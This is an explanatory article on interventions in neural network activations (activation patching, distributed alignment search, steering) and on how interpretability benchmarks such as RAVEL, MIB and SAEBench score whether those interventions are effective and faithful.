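# Effective and faithful interventions on neural network activations

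## How researchers intervene on activations

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it. One of its main methods is intervention, in which researchers run a network on some input, change a few of its internal numbers partway through, let the rest of the computation run as usual, and observe the output. An intervention is *effective* if it changes the output in the intended way. It is *faithful* if it changes only the variable the researchers meant to change, and does so through the mechanism the network itself uses. An intervention can be effective without being faithful. This difference matters because much of the current understanding of language models' internals rests on interventions, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) points out.

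### Activations, and why reading them is not enough

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position it computes a list of numbers, a vector, and that vector is an *activation*. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, the main activation at each position has 896 numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, this main activation goes by the name of *residual stream*, and each layer only adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ, slightly simplified, as

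h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

The attention part brings in information from other positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part works on each position separately. So the activation over the word "Colosseum" starts as an encoding of the token alone and gains more information as it passes through the layers.

To find out what information an activation contains, researchers train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict some property of the input from the activation. If the probe does well on new examples, the activation contains information about that property, but the network may not use it.

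Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether probes can detect information that a network's task doesn't require. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks trained only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task, while others trained on an ordinary sample of the same size. The researchers then probed all of them for tense. With the simplest network, the probe was right 82.2% of the time after past-tense training and 82.4% after ordinary training, where guessing would give 50%. Much of the information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with, since the probe's accuracy fell to about 60% when the starting vectors were random. Because probes can detect information the task doesn't need, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends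 using them only to generate hypotheses, which interventions then have to test.

### One interchange intervention, step by step

The standard intervention copies an activation from one run of the network into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find out which activations matter for recalling the city, a researcher does the following:

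1. Run the network on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation at one chosen site, say a middle layer, over the last token of the landmark's name. This is the *source run*.
2. Run the network on "The Colosseum is in". This is the *base run*.
3. When the base run reaches the chosen site, overwrite its activation with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers compute as usual, and read off the answer.

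If the answer is now "Paris", the change must have come from the copied activation, because the prompt is still about the Colosseum. Researchers call this an *interchange intervention* or *activation patching*, and they usually repeat it over many layers and positions to map where the swap has an effect. How informative a successful swap is depends heavily on the site. For example, swapping the activation at the last token after the last layer is bound to produce "Paris", because the answer depends on nothing else.

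Copying an activation from another prompt has two advantages over setting it to zero. First, the researcher can choose what to change. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, observe that an activation in the Colosseum run holds many pieces of information, including that the sentence is in English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence states a fact about a location. Zeroing the activation does damage if any of these matters, but copying changes only what differs between the two prompts. Copying from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark, while copying from "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes the language and keeps the landmark. Second, a copied value is one that the network produces for some input, whereas a zero or random noise may be nothing like what later layers normally receive, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) mention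 in their benchmark *MIB*.

### Changing one direction and leaving the rest

Copying the whole activation still moves everything in which the two prompts differ. To change less, researchers swap only a *subspace*, meaning a direction or a set of directions in the space of possible activations. For a single direction, take a vector v of length 1. The projection p = v · h measures how far an activation h extends along v. The intervention gives the base activation the source's projection and leaves everything at right angles to v alone:

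h_patched = h_base + (p_source − p_base) v

A toy network shows what this buys. It comes from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and has to answer "true" only when both are 1. Its activation has just two numbers:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

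It outputs "true" when the score h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero. h₁ and h₂ each depend on both inputs, but the projection of (h₁, h₂) onto the direction v = (0.94, 0.34) equals x₁.

Now let the base inputs be (0, 1) and the source inputs (1, 0). The activations are (−0.34, 0.94) and (0.94, 0.34), with projections 0 and 1, so

h_patched = (−0.34, 0.94) + (1 − 0) × (0.94, 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28)

The score is 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, and the answer changes to "true". This is correct when the first input is now 1 and the second is still 1, even though both original runs gave "false".

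| Copied into the base run (0, 1) | Resulting activation | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−0.34, 0.94) | −1.20 | false |
| The whole activation from (1, 0) | (0.94, 0.34) | −0.52 | false |
| Only h₁, from (1, 1) | (0.60, 0.94) | −0.26 | false |
| Only the part along v, from (1, 0) or (1, 1) | (0.60, 1.28) | 0.08 | true |

The third row shows the problem with intervening on single numbers. The source's first input is 1 there too, so the answer should be "true", but h₁ also carries some information about the second input. For a subspace of several orthogonal directions, the same formula applies to each direction, and the changes add up.

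Some directions have no effect at all on what comes next. The toy network's score depends on the activation only through the sum h₁ + h₂, which is multiplication by the one-row matrix [1 1], and

[1 1] × (1, −1) = 1 − 1 = 0

Adding any multiple of (1, −1) to the activation does not change the score. The *null space* of a matrix is the set of all directions with this property. In large models null spaces are big. Inside an MLP, the network expands its input into a much longer vector and then shrinks it again with a matrix; if that matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions. The longer vector influences the rest of the network only through this matrix, so, as Makelov and colleagues explain, a swap along a null-space direction there does not change the MLP's output or the model's answer. A probe could still read a property from that direction, even though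 the network does not use it. For example, the activations for the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum may differ along the direction, which would let a probe tell the landmarks apart.

### High-level causal models and distributed alignment search

In the Eiffel Tower example, it is easy to see what answer a successful swap should give, but researchers testing more interesting hypotheses need to write down their predictions. To do this, they propose a *high-level causal model*, a small set of named variables and rules connecting them that describes what the network might compute.

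Mueller and colleagues give the example of adding two-digit numbers by carrying the one. Their causal model has a variable for the carry, which is 1 when the last digits add up to ten or more. If the base is "17+25=", the carry is 1 and the sum is 42. If the source is "30+47=", the carry is 0 and the sum is 77. Replacing only the base's carry with the source's makes the causal model give 32. This prediction is rather demanding because 32 is the wrong answer to both sums. An answer of 77 from the network would mean that the swap had transferred the source's whole sum, while an answer of 42 would mean that it had transferred nothing that affected the output.

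Geiger and colleagues introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which uses training to find the directions that hold the carry, if any do. The researchers choose a layer, a position and a number of dimensions, and start from arbitrary directions. For each pair of a base and a source, the causal model gives the answer the network should produce after the swap. The network then runs with the current subspace swapped, and a loss function measures how far its output is from that answer. Gradient descent, the same procedure that trains networks, adjusts the directions to reduce the loss. The network's weights stay frozen, so the training changes only the subspace.

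DAS can find structure that a search through individual numbers misses. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. Their causal model had one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for the second. With DAS's best subspaces, the network gave the answer the causal model predicted after every swap they scored. With the best groups of individual numbers, it did so 60% of the time, where chance is about 50%.

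### Scoring the result

Those percentages are *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the prediction of the high-level causal model. Mueller and colleagues report that DAS, at its best layer in Meta's open model Llama-3.1 8B, reaches an IIA of 65% for the carry variable and 99% for the answer to multiple-choice science questions. They counted only examples that the network had answered correctly without intervention, so errors in the network's ordinary addition do not explain the lower figure.

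IIA records each swap only as a hit or a miss. The *logit difference* also shows how far the swap moved the model's output. A logit is the raw score a model assigns to a possible next token, and the logit difference here is the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". Suppose it is −4 in the base run and +5 in the source run. A swap that brings the base run to −1 has moved it a third of the way to the source value, but "Rome" still scores higher, so IIA counts a miss. A swap that brings it to +1 counts as a hit, and so does one that brings it to +20, far above the source run's own value. Tanyel and Ayvaz describe IIA, on tasks with two competing answers, as a threshold on the logit difference, and note that it can therefore hide such an excess.

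### Steering, removal, and what a changed output shows

Researchers can also change an activation without copying from a second run. In *steering*, they add a fixed vector to the activation, h + αv, where α sets the strength. The vector v is often the average activation on prompts that bring out some behavior, such as refusing a request, minus the average on prompts that do not. To *remove* a concept, they subtract the activation's projection on a probe's direction, h − (v · h)v for a v of length 1, and check whether the network gets worse at its task. If it does not, Barez and colleagues caution, the information may still matter, since the network may hold a second copy elsewhere. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats all of these within one theory of interventions. For a single direction, each intervention changes the activation's projection: a subspace swap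 sets it to the source's value, removal sets it to zero, and steering shifts it by a fixed amount.

All of these methods provide evidence by changing the model's output. Suppose a swap changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The swapped part of the activation may have encoded the landmark, the landmark's city, or only the word the model was about to produce, since all three would give this result. If DAS found the direction, the swap may also work by a route the network doesn't ordinarily use, because DAS's training objective rewards only the right output. Makelov and colleagues argue that such a swap can work by activating a normally dormant pathway. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" for these cases and hold that at an IIA of 100% the causal model is a faithful explanation of the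 network's behavior under the interventions performed. It is unresolved whether a changed answer shows that the activation encodes the target variable and that the network uses it, or only that the activation can be made to change the answer.

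## What "effective" and "faithful" mean

An intervention is effective if it changes the output as intended, and researchers have to specify the intended change before they see the result. For an interchange intervention, the intended output is the answer that the high-level causal model predicts, such as 32 in the addition example. For steering, researchers may only want the model to refuse more requests. Effectiveness is usually a matter of degree, and researchers can measure it from the output alone.

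Faithfulness is harder to measure because it concerns what happens inside the network. A faithful intervention meets three conditions:

1. The target variable takes the intended value.
2. Every variable that does not causally depend on the target variable keeps its value.
3. The effect reaches the output through the mechanism that the network uses on natural inputs, which for a language model means ordinary text.

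### Which variables should change

The rule about other variables exempts those that depend on the target. An example from Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, shows why. They gave BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door". The missing verb should be "locks", because the subject is singular. Now suppose that researchers intervene to make the subject plural:

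- The subject's number is the target variable, so it should change from singular to plural.
- The verb form depends on the subject's number, so it should change from "locks" to "lock".
- The number of "keys" does not depend on the subject's number, so it should stay plural.

If a faithful intervention also had to preserve the verb form, it could not be effective here, because the verb form is the output. The exemption follows from the definition of an intervention on a causal model. As Geiger and colleagues define it, the researcher sets one variable and the model's own mechanisms determine all the others. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) concludes that, in causal systems in general, a variable can therefore change only if a chain of causes leads to it from the one the researcher set.

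In practice, changing the subject's number may well also change the number of "keys". One safeguard is to copy activations from a source sentence that differs only in the subject's number, here "the boys with the keys". The survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) describes this approach as precise. Methods that learn from ordinary text what a plural subject looks like lack this protection, because the two numbers are correlated. In Canby and colleagues' test sentences with a noun like "keys" before the verb, that noun was plural in about 14% of sentences with a singular subject and about 29% of sentences with a plural one. A classifier trained to detect plural subjects can therefore rely partly on the nearby noun, and an intervention that uses the classifier may then change both numbers. Canby and colleagues measure how thoroughly an intervention changes the target (completeness)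 and how little it changes the rest (selectivity).

### A network that answers several questions

A toy network makes it possible to check everything by hand. For the name of a city, it computes an activation with two numbers, (a, b). The number a is 1 for French cities and 0 for Italian ones, and b is 1 for national capitals and 0 for other cities. The network uses them to answer three questions:

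- Which country is it in? "France" if a is above 0.5, otherwise "Italy".
- Is it a capital? "Yes" if b is above 0.5, otherwise "no".
- Is it the capital of France? "Yes" if a + b is above 1.5, otherwise "no".

The base run is on Milan, with activation (0, 0), and the source run is on Paris, with activation (1, 1). The target variable is the country.

Copying both numbers gives (1, 1), and the network outputs "France" as the city's country, so the intervention is effective for the country question. But the network would now also output "yes" when asked whether the city is a capital. Nobody meant to change that answer, so the intervention is unfaithful. Copying *a* alone gives (1, 0), the activation that Lyon would produce. The network again outputs "France", and it still outputs "no" for the capital question, so this intervention is both effective and faithful.

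| Combination | Copied into the Milan run | Resulting activation | Question and intended answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective and faithful | a | (1, 0) | Which country? France | France |
| Effective but unfaithful | a and b | (1, 1) | Which country? France | France |
| Faithful but ineffective | a | (1, 0) | Capital of France? Yes | no |
| Neither | b | (0, 1) | Which country? France | Italy |

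The country question cannot distinguish the first two rows because the answer is "France" in both. In the third row, the intervention has changed only the country, and the network correctly outputs "no" because the city is now French but still not a capital. The intervention is ineffective only because the researchers wanted a "yes". If they had used a causal model to determine the intended answer, they would have expected "no" and counted the intervention as a success. Trying interventions until one produced "yes" would lead them to copy both numbers, which is unfaithful.

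All of these swaps act through numbers that the network normally uses. If the answer to the country question also depended on a third number c, which is 0 for every city but pushes the answer toward "France" when raised, then setting c to 1 would produce "France" while a stayed at 0. That swap would fail the requirement about the mechanism. The number c is a simple example of a dormant direction.

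### From a changed answer to a changed variable

Researchers often infer from a changed answer that they have changed the target variable. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The base run and the source run differ in the target variable.
2. The researchers changed the activation at one site and let the rest of the network compute as usual.
3. The output became the answer that the causal model gives when the target variable takes the source's value.
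4. The output would not have become this answer unless the intervention had given the target variable the source's value. (This premise can fail.)
5. So the intervention gave the target variable the source's value.

The researchers' choice of inputs and method guarantees the first two premises, and they observe the third, but nothing in the experiment guarantees the fourth. BERT may switch from "locks" to "lock" because the intervention made the subject plural, or because it acted directly on the verb BERT was about to produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) constructs a small circuit in which an intervention flips the decision by activating a unit that is inactive on every natural input. Even when the argument succeeds, it shows only that the target variable took the intended value. In the toy network,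 for example, copying both numbers does set the country to France.

Tanyel and Ayvaz show that a larger change in the output is not by itself better evidence that the swapped part encodes the variable. Repeating the experiment at many sites is not enough either, because a proposed mechanism can fit every result from patching one site at a time and still lead to wrong predictions about what happens when two components change together (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026, *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*).

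Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, analyze the same gap for steering. If adding a vector reliably makes a model refuse, this shows that the vector can control refusal, but not that the model has an internal refusal variable. The vector may mix several concepts, be one of many that work, or exploit a shortcut. As evidence for such a variable, they would want to see that the vector also works on other kinds of input, that its effect is specific, and ideally that interventions on it combine properly with the model's other computations.

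### Testing whether later computation uses the new value

An experiment in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) comes close to this last test. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model, on a puzzle in which each move changes a state and the model writes the new state after every move. The state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They changed the activation at the token where the model had written this bit, editing only a 16-dimensional subspace, so that the activation encoded the opposite value. They left the token itself unchanged.

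If the model uses the activation as its record of the state, it should apply the next move to the edited state. It did so 80% of the time under one set of rules for the moves and 91% under another. Editing the same number of random directions instead had this effect about 2% of the time.

The edit might still have pushed the model toward one answer, so the researchers kept the edited state and varied the upcoming move. The model's next state changed to match. Its answers agreed with the actual move more often than with the alternative move, by 57 percentage points under the first set of rules and 68 under the second. A fixed push toward one answer would not produce this pattern. The result is good evidence that the edit set the target variable and that later computation used the new value as it uses values the model computes itself. This evidence comes only from a model trained to write out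 its states.

They then tested steering with *function vectors*. To make one, researchers average the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. On the puzzle, a function vector produced the intended next state in 64% of new examples under the first set of rules, compared with 80% for the direct edit. The two interventions had similar effects on the output, but at most 13.4% of the vector's squared length lay in the subspace used for the direct edit, so it was mostly a different change to the activation. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that later layers could still have converted it into the same change of state.

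The researchers tested whether steering recreates the activation that a model naturally has when it performs a task. They used two word tasks, translating English into Spanish with a Llama model and putting verbs into the past tense with a Qwen model. Each prompt contained examples of the task, but the answers were shuffled among the examples so that they no longer demonstrated the task. The natural activation came from an unshuffled prompt. The researchers measured how far each intervention moved the model toward the right answer. They defined 100% as the effect of copying the last token's activation from the unshuffled prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer.

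| Intervention at the chosen layer only | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the activation from the unshuffled prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the function vector, scaled to the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add the function vector at its usual strength | 54.4% | 82.4% |

At its usual strength, the vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. The vector was effective, but restoring the natural activation at that layer did almost nothing, so the vector did not work by restoring it. In Qwen, three other vectors of the same length, including another task's function vector, worked at least as well. The experiment does not show how the vector does work. It also covers only one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, so it cannot show how common such cases are.

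A simpler check is to compare the effects of adding and removing a direction. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) treats these effects as separate properties, because adding a direction may control the output even if the unmodified model does not depend on it.

### An early attempt to train for both

*Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (Stoehr, Du and colleagues, 2024) was an early paper to use both words explicitly. It looks for interventions that are effective, faithful and *minimal*, where minimal means changing activations in only a few places. It compares steering with activation scaling. Steering in this paper adds a learned vector v to each activation, giving h + βv, while activation scaling only rescales each activation using a learned number α, giving h(1 + βα). In both, β = 1 should make the model favor the correct answer, and β = −1 the wrong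 one.

The experiments used two tasks. In the first, the prompt states a falsehood, such as that the capital of Germany is Paris, and then asks for the capital, so the model has to choose between "Berlin" and "Paris". In the second, *indirect object identification*, the model completes a sentence like "When Anne met with Tom, Tom gave the book to" and should choose "Anne" over "Tom".

Training maximizes a weighted sum of three terms. Let c and w be the logits of the correct and the wrong answer, and p the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens. A plus sign marks values under β = 1, a minus sign marks values under β = −1, and p without a sign belongs to the unmodified model. Averaged over the prompts, the terms are

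effectiveness = −[max(0, w₊ − c₊ + m) + max(0, c₋ − w₋ + m)]

faithfulness = −[KL(p₊ ‖ p) + KL(p₋ ‖ p)]

minimality = −(sum of the absolute values of all learned numbers)

The margin m is how much the favored answer should win by. The researchers set m to 0 when they evaluate an intervention, so an effectiveness of 0 means the intended answer always wins. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q ‖ p) = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ), which is 0 when two distributions are equal and grows as they become more different.

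In GPT-2 Small, the researchers varied the margin and the weights of the terms to find the best trade-offs. Activation scaling and steering vectors each produced about half of the best trade-offs between effectiveness and faithfulness, but activation scaling produced about 85% of those between effectiveness and minimality. Interventions that were highly effective on the training prompts tended to have low faithfulness on new prompts, which Stoehr and colleagues interpret as overfitting. Steering vectors also lost effectiveness when the wording changed. With one choice of settings on the capitals task, they scored −0.06 on the training prompts and −0.12 on new prompts with the same wording, but −2.16 on prompts with a different template.

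The faithfulness term does not quite match its description, however. In words, they call an intervention faithful if it affects only the answer tokens, but the formula compares the probabilities of all tokens, including the answers. Take a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8, the wrong answer 0.1 and one unrelated token 0.1. An intervention changes this to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). Only the two answers have traded places, so by the verbal definition the intervention is perfectly faithful. Yet the divergence is

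0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) = 0.7 ln 8 ≈ 1.46 nats

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. An intervention that produces (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) fails to flip the answer and doubles the probability of the unrelated token, but its divergence is only about 0.05 nats.

Some of the trade-off therefore follows from the formulas themselves. A fully effective intervention must make the model favor the correct answer when β = 1 and the wrong one when β = −1. Unless the model starts out undecided, one of these settings reverses its preference, and any reversal has a positive divergence. A simple fix would be to add the probabilities of the two answers before computing the divergence. The perfect swap would then leave the distribution at (0.9, 0.1), with a divergence of 0, while the intervention that favors the unrelated token would still have a positive divergence.

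Even with this repair, the term would test only whether other tokens keep their probabilities on the same prompt. In the toy network, copying both numbers would pass that test on the country question, and the damage would appear only if someone asked whether the city is a capital. Detecting this kind of damage requires questions about other attributes. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark, RAVEL, that has separate questions about a city's country, continent and language.

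The objective also does not measure whether an intervention works through the network's own mechanism. When Stoehr and colleagues trained steering vectors five times on the same prompt, the vectors pointed in different directions each time. Success on the objective therefore does not show which direction the network uses. They say that an effective intervention may be necessary to show where a behavior is located but is not sufficient, because interventions elsewhere may work equally well.

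### Other things that researchers call faithful

Much of the literature applies the word to circuits instead of interventions. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components that researchers propose as responsible for some behavior, and it is faithful if it reproduces the whole network's behavior. To test this, they replace the activations outside the circuit with those from another input and measure the logit difference m. Arad and colleagues give the score as

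faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(network) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" is a circuit with no components. If the logit difference is 5 for the whole network, −3 for the empty circuit and 3 for the proposed circuit, the faithfulness is (3 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.75. The score rates the choice of components. It does not say whether a swap of one variable preserved the others.

Arad and colleagues also call a variable in a causal model a "faithful summary" of a component's role when intervening on the variable has the same effect as intervening on the component. Wu and colleagues use "faithful" in the same sense when they call a causal model with an IIA of 100% a faithful explanation.

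More generally, an explanation is faithful if it is true of the model it is about. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests scores meant to show how much each feature of an activation matters. The scores explain a probe's output, but the paper tests them by removing or strengthening the features and measuring the language model's own behavior. Grant and colleagues ask how faithfully explanations from interventions describe the model in its natural state. An unfaithful intervention can lead researchers to an unfaithful explanation.

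In causal discovery, where researchers try to infer causes from data, faithfulness is an assumption about the system they are studying. One version is that intervening on a variable changes everything downstream of it. *Relaxing Faithfulness* replaces this with a weaker assumption, because effects along two paths can cancel out.

### Which conditions a claim requires

Someone who steers a model to refuse harmful requests may need only the first two conditions, that refusal changes as intended and that the model's other abilities stay intact. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) selects interventions in roughly this way. For each behavior, it chooses the strength with the largest gain among those that keep capability loss within set limits, without considering the mechanism.

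Preservation matters even for such practical purposes. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the intervention that most improved numerical accuracy also made the model drift out of the required language, so fewer of its answers were both correct and in the right language.

A claim about mechanism needs all three conditions, but in a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the methods support. That figure depends on how strongly one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely.

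A developer who needs a steering vector to work on untested inputs has a practical reason to ask about its mechanism. Barez and colleagues note that a direction found for one task or kind of input may not work reliably on another. This gives some support to Joshi and colleagues' reply to a version of the view that if an intervention works, its mechanism doesn't matter in practice. In the version they discuss, success at well-chosen test tasks is the right measure of progress. They reply that such success supports broader conclusions only if it rules out explanations that would also do well on the test but fail on the real goal.

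Grant and colleagues also stress that the same intervention can be harmless for one claim and misleading for another. In the earlier toy network, whose score depends on h₁ + h₂, adding (1, −1) doesn't change the score, so a claim about the score is safe. But it raises h₁'s contribution by 1 and lowers h₂'s by 1, so a claim about what each number contributes would be wrong.

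## Testing whether other answers stay the same

A researcher who has changed one variable can check the others by prompting the network about them. Suppose a swap is meant to change the country of Paris to that of Tokyo. The network should then answer "Japan" when asked what country Paris is in, but still answer "French" when asked what language people in Paris speak. This test catches swaps that change too much, but it can't show how a swap works because it uses only outputs.

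### How RAVEL scores a swap

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a test of this kind that several later benchmarks have adopted. It covers five types of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each type has its own attributes. A city has a country, a continent, a language, a latitude, a longitude and a timezone. To test a subspace that supposedly holds the country, a researcher does the following:

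1. Keep only cities and prompts that the model handles well. For Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, Huang and colleagues kept 800 cities and 90 prompt templates, on which the model was right 97.1% of the time.
2. Run a source prompt such as "Tokyo is a large city" and save the activation over the last token of the city's name.
3. Run a base prompt about the target attribute, such as "Paris is in the country of", and swap the subspace. The correct answer is now "Japan".
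4. Make the same swap in prompts about the other attributes. For "People in Paris speak", the correct answer is still "French".

Three scores summarize the results:

Cause = share of swaps in step 3 that produce the source city's value

Isolate = share of swaps in step 4 that leave the base city's own value, averaged over the other attributes

Disentangle = (Cause + Isolate) / 2

The Cause score measures whether the swap is effective, and the Isolate score measures whether the other answers stay the same. *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (2026) applies the same scores to a different kind of knowledge, formal statements about classes of things.

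Doing nothing gives a Cause score near 0% and an Isolate score near 100%, while turning Paris into Tokyo in every respect gives the reverse. Neither intervention succeeds, yet both average about 50%, so the two scores are more informative when reported separately.

A test also needs some questions whose answers should change. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) gives an example from indirect object identification, the task of choosing between "Anne" and "Tom". Changing the subject's position changes which name is correct, and doing nothing then scores 33.3%, compared with 80.1% for the paper's own method. In this test, the correct name stays the same when the subject's identity changes, so doing nothing scores 100%. Every method except copying the whole activation also scores within a point of the maximum, so accuracy is almost useless here for identifying the best method.

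### The first results

Huang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing what to swap in Llama 2:

- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most, and a probe then selects among them.
- A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and a probe selects the relevant features.
- The adversarial probe method finds the directions a probe needs in order to predict the attribute.
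- Masking selects individual numbers in the activation by training on swaps.
- DAS trains a subspace on swaps, as described earlier.

Ordinary masking and DAS train only for the Cause score. Huang and colleagues added multi-task versions, which also train for the Isolate score. Their loss is

L = L_cause + (average of L_isolate over the other attributes)

The table gives the results in percent for entities that the methods had not seen in training.

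| Method | Cause, cities | Isolate, cities | Disentangle, cities | Disentangle, all five types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 42.2 | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 23.7 | 81.9 | 52.8 | 48.6 |
| Adversarial probe | 46.2 | 51.6 | 48.9 | 48.8 |
| Masking | 61.0 | 52.6 | 56.8 | 52.2 |
| DAS | 73.0 | 51.3 | 62.1 | 56.5 |
| Multi-task masking | 59.9 | 63.8 | 61.8 | 53.7 |
| Multi-task DAS | 57.1 | 89.8 | 73.4 | 60.1 |

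Copying the whole activation scored 40.5% over all five types. This is worse than doing nothing, so copying must have changed other answers and sometimes failed to transfer the intended one.

The sparse autoencoder's combined score on cities makes it look better than its separate scores do. For a city's language, it preserved 91.8% of the other answers but changed the language in only 5.0% of swaps, so it had little effect of any kind. Plain DAS found a country subspace that changed the country in 83.8% of swaps but preserved only 30.1% of the other answers. Multi-task training raised preservation to 82.7% but reduced successful country changes to 65.6%. Huang and colleagues found a similar trade-off with subspace size, as larger subspaces generally raised the Cause score and lowered the Isolate score.

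Multi-task training doesn't always help. On new verbs, multi-task DAS preserved 90.2% of the other answers but produced the intended change only 8.8% of the time. The average of the two, 49.5%, was slightly below that of plain DAS. A verb's attributes, such as its past tense, pronunciation and definition, all follow from which word it is, so there may have been little for the method to separate.

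### MIB and the 2025 shared task

Those results are from 2024, on a model that was already a year old. Mueller and colleagues' 2025 benchmark has a causal variable track, which tests how well a method can find a given variable in an activation. They included RAVEL in this track, using two newer models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, and three attributes of cities: country, continent and language.

They also replaced the separate scores with a single IIA. Half of the base prompts ask about the attribute that the swap targets, so the answer should change, and the other half ask about a different attribute, so the answer should stay the same. Making no swap therefore scores about 50%, or a little more because some pairs of cities share a country or a continent. Half of the source prompts ask about a different attribute from the base prompt, and the other half are Wikipedia sentences that mention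 a city without asking anything.

The table shows each method's IIA, in percent, at its best layer. The last two rows come from Arad and colleagues' report on the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, an open competition on the same benchmark.

| Method | Gemma: continent | Gemma: country | Gemma: language | Llama: continent | Llama: country | Llama: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |
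| Masking, sparse autoencoder features | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Masking, individual numbers | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| DAS with a simple non-linear function | – | – | – | 89 | 79 | 79 |
| DAS with a small non-linear network | – | – | – | 89 | 78 | 79 |

Copying the whole activation is useful for measuring how much effect the network's own activation has, but it can't pass a test of preservation because it changes every attribute at once. Mueller and colleagues show this layer by layer for the country variable in Gemma-2 2B. With Wikipedia sentences as sources, copying the full vector gave an IIA around or below 50% at both token positions they tried. DAS improved from the early to the middle layers, where it picked up a meaningful signal at the last token of the city's name. With question prompts as sources, which are easier, DAS reached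 a high IIA in layers 18 and 19.

DAS clearly separates the country from the other attributes better than a full copy does, but its best score over both kinds of source is 67%, about a third of the way from the score with no intervention to a perfect score. Country was also the hardest of the three variables for DAS in both models.

In the shared task, one team entered this track, with two extensions of DAS. One passes the features through a simple non-linear function, and the other adds a small neural network during training. On Llama-3.1 8B, they raised the IIA for country from 64% to 79% and 78%. Arad and colleagues call these gains significant but ask for more controls, because a flexible enough method can find a variable that the model doesn't have. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) demonstrates this on indirect object identification, where an eight-layer non-linear map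 reached near-perfect IIA even on randomly initialized models, which had not learned the task. The shared-task methods are much simpler, and the simpler of the two did just as well on RAVEL. Running them on an untrained copy of Llama would show how much of the gain comes from the methods' flexibility.

Methods that look for structure without labels have also improved. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes one that finds different directions in different regions of activation space. It uses labels only afterward, to select the parts that match the variable. The method outperformed DAS on the continent variable and, in Llama-3.1 8B, came within two points of DAS on the other benchmark variables tested.

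### SAEBench

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) use RAVEL to compare sparse autoencoders. Their benchmark evaluates more than 200 of them on eight measures. The RAVEL measure covers three attributes of cities and three of Nobel laureates. They encode the activations over "Paris" and "Tokyo", for example, as dictionary features and train a mask that decides which feature values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. They then turn the edited features back into an activation and let the model continue. Half of the mask's 7,000 training examples reward a changed answer and half reward a preserved one.

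Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn features at several levels of generality at once, did best on this measure. They were slightly worse than some other types at reconstructing activations, the usual test of an autoencoder, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that related attributes end up in separate features.

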